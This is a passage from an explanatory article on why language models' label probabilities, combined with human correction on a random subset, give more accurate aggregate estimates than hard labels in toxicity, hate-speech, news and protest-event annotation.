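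For Gemma 3 12B, post-training reduced the variance of the estimates from 0.033 to 0.001 but raised the average bias from about 1 percentage point to 10. The post-trained version was still more accurate for a single estimate. Averaging many estimates would remove much of the pretrained version's variance but not the post-trained version's bias. However, the bias figures are averages over comments, so overestimates and underestimates partly cancel, and the pretrained version's bias on individual comments may be larger than 1 point.

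Amin and colleagues limit their claim to aggregate judgments of toxicity and chatbot safety. They caution against extending it to politics, taste or cultural values without new validation. They recommend regular human checks because a stable model can keep repeating a biased estimate. They acknowledge that an average omits disagreement within the group, and that some decisions require the affected people to take part no matter how accurate the model is.

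### Why probabilities help even when only an average is wanted

Even when a developer wants only an average, reducing each prediction from a full set of probabilities to its most likely answer can make the final average or comparison less accurate.

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had models score chatbot replies from 1 to 9. Suppose a model gives each of two replies a 55 percent chance of a 7, with the other 45 percent on 8 for the first and on 6 for the second. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the means are 7.45 and 6.55. Across several ways of comparing replies, using the mean was more accurate than using the most likely answer in 92 of 120 cases. Having the model reason first made its probabilities less spread out and reduced the benefit of taking the mean.

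Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, studied the use of model labels in statistical analysis. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B classified news sentences, possible hate speech and protest events by stating a probability for each category. Wang and Li then estimated quantities such as how much more often partisan outlets published opinion than centrist ones did, using either the probabilities or the hard labels derived from the same answers.

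People's labels for a random subset can correct the model's bias. For a simple average, the corrected estimate is

model's average over all texts + average of (human label − model's prediction) over the subset

The correction is more precise when the gaps between human labels and predictions vary less. Suppose that in a large collection of comments, half have a 0.05 probability of being labeled toxic by a person and the other half have a 0.45 probability. The hard label is "not toxic" for every comment, so the gaps have a variance of 0.1875. If the predictions are the correct probabilities instead, the variance is 0.1475, and the researcher needs 21 percent fewer human labels for the same precision.

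The real gains were smaller, but they were consistent once human correction was added. Probabilities then gave lower error than hard labels in all nine combinations of model and dataset, compared with five of nine without correction. Error fell by 3.4 to 20.8 percent when Wang and Li used the model's output directly, and by 0.6 to 4.1 percent when they first fitted a regression to predict human labels from it. With the regression, probabilities reduced the number of human labels needed by roughly 6 to 12 percent for news sentences and 7 to 11 percent for protest events, but only 0 to 6 percent for hate speech.

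Even with correction, using a model can make estimates worse. For hate speech, using the model's output directly gave worse estimates than using human labels alone in five of six cases. Fitting the regression first avoided this, and with probabilities as input, the resulting estimates were better than those from human labels alone in all nine combinations.

In all six comparisons where several people had labeled the same text, the probabilities also matched the split among annotators more closely than hard labels did. But the main analysis used the annotators' most common choice as the human label, with ties settled in advance. The correction therefore makes estimates about majority labels more precise. A researcher who wants to know how many people consider a comment hateful would need to use the annotators' vote shares in the correction instead.
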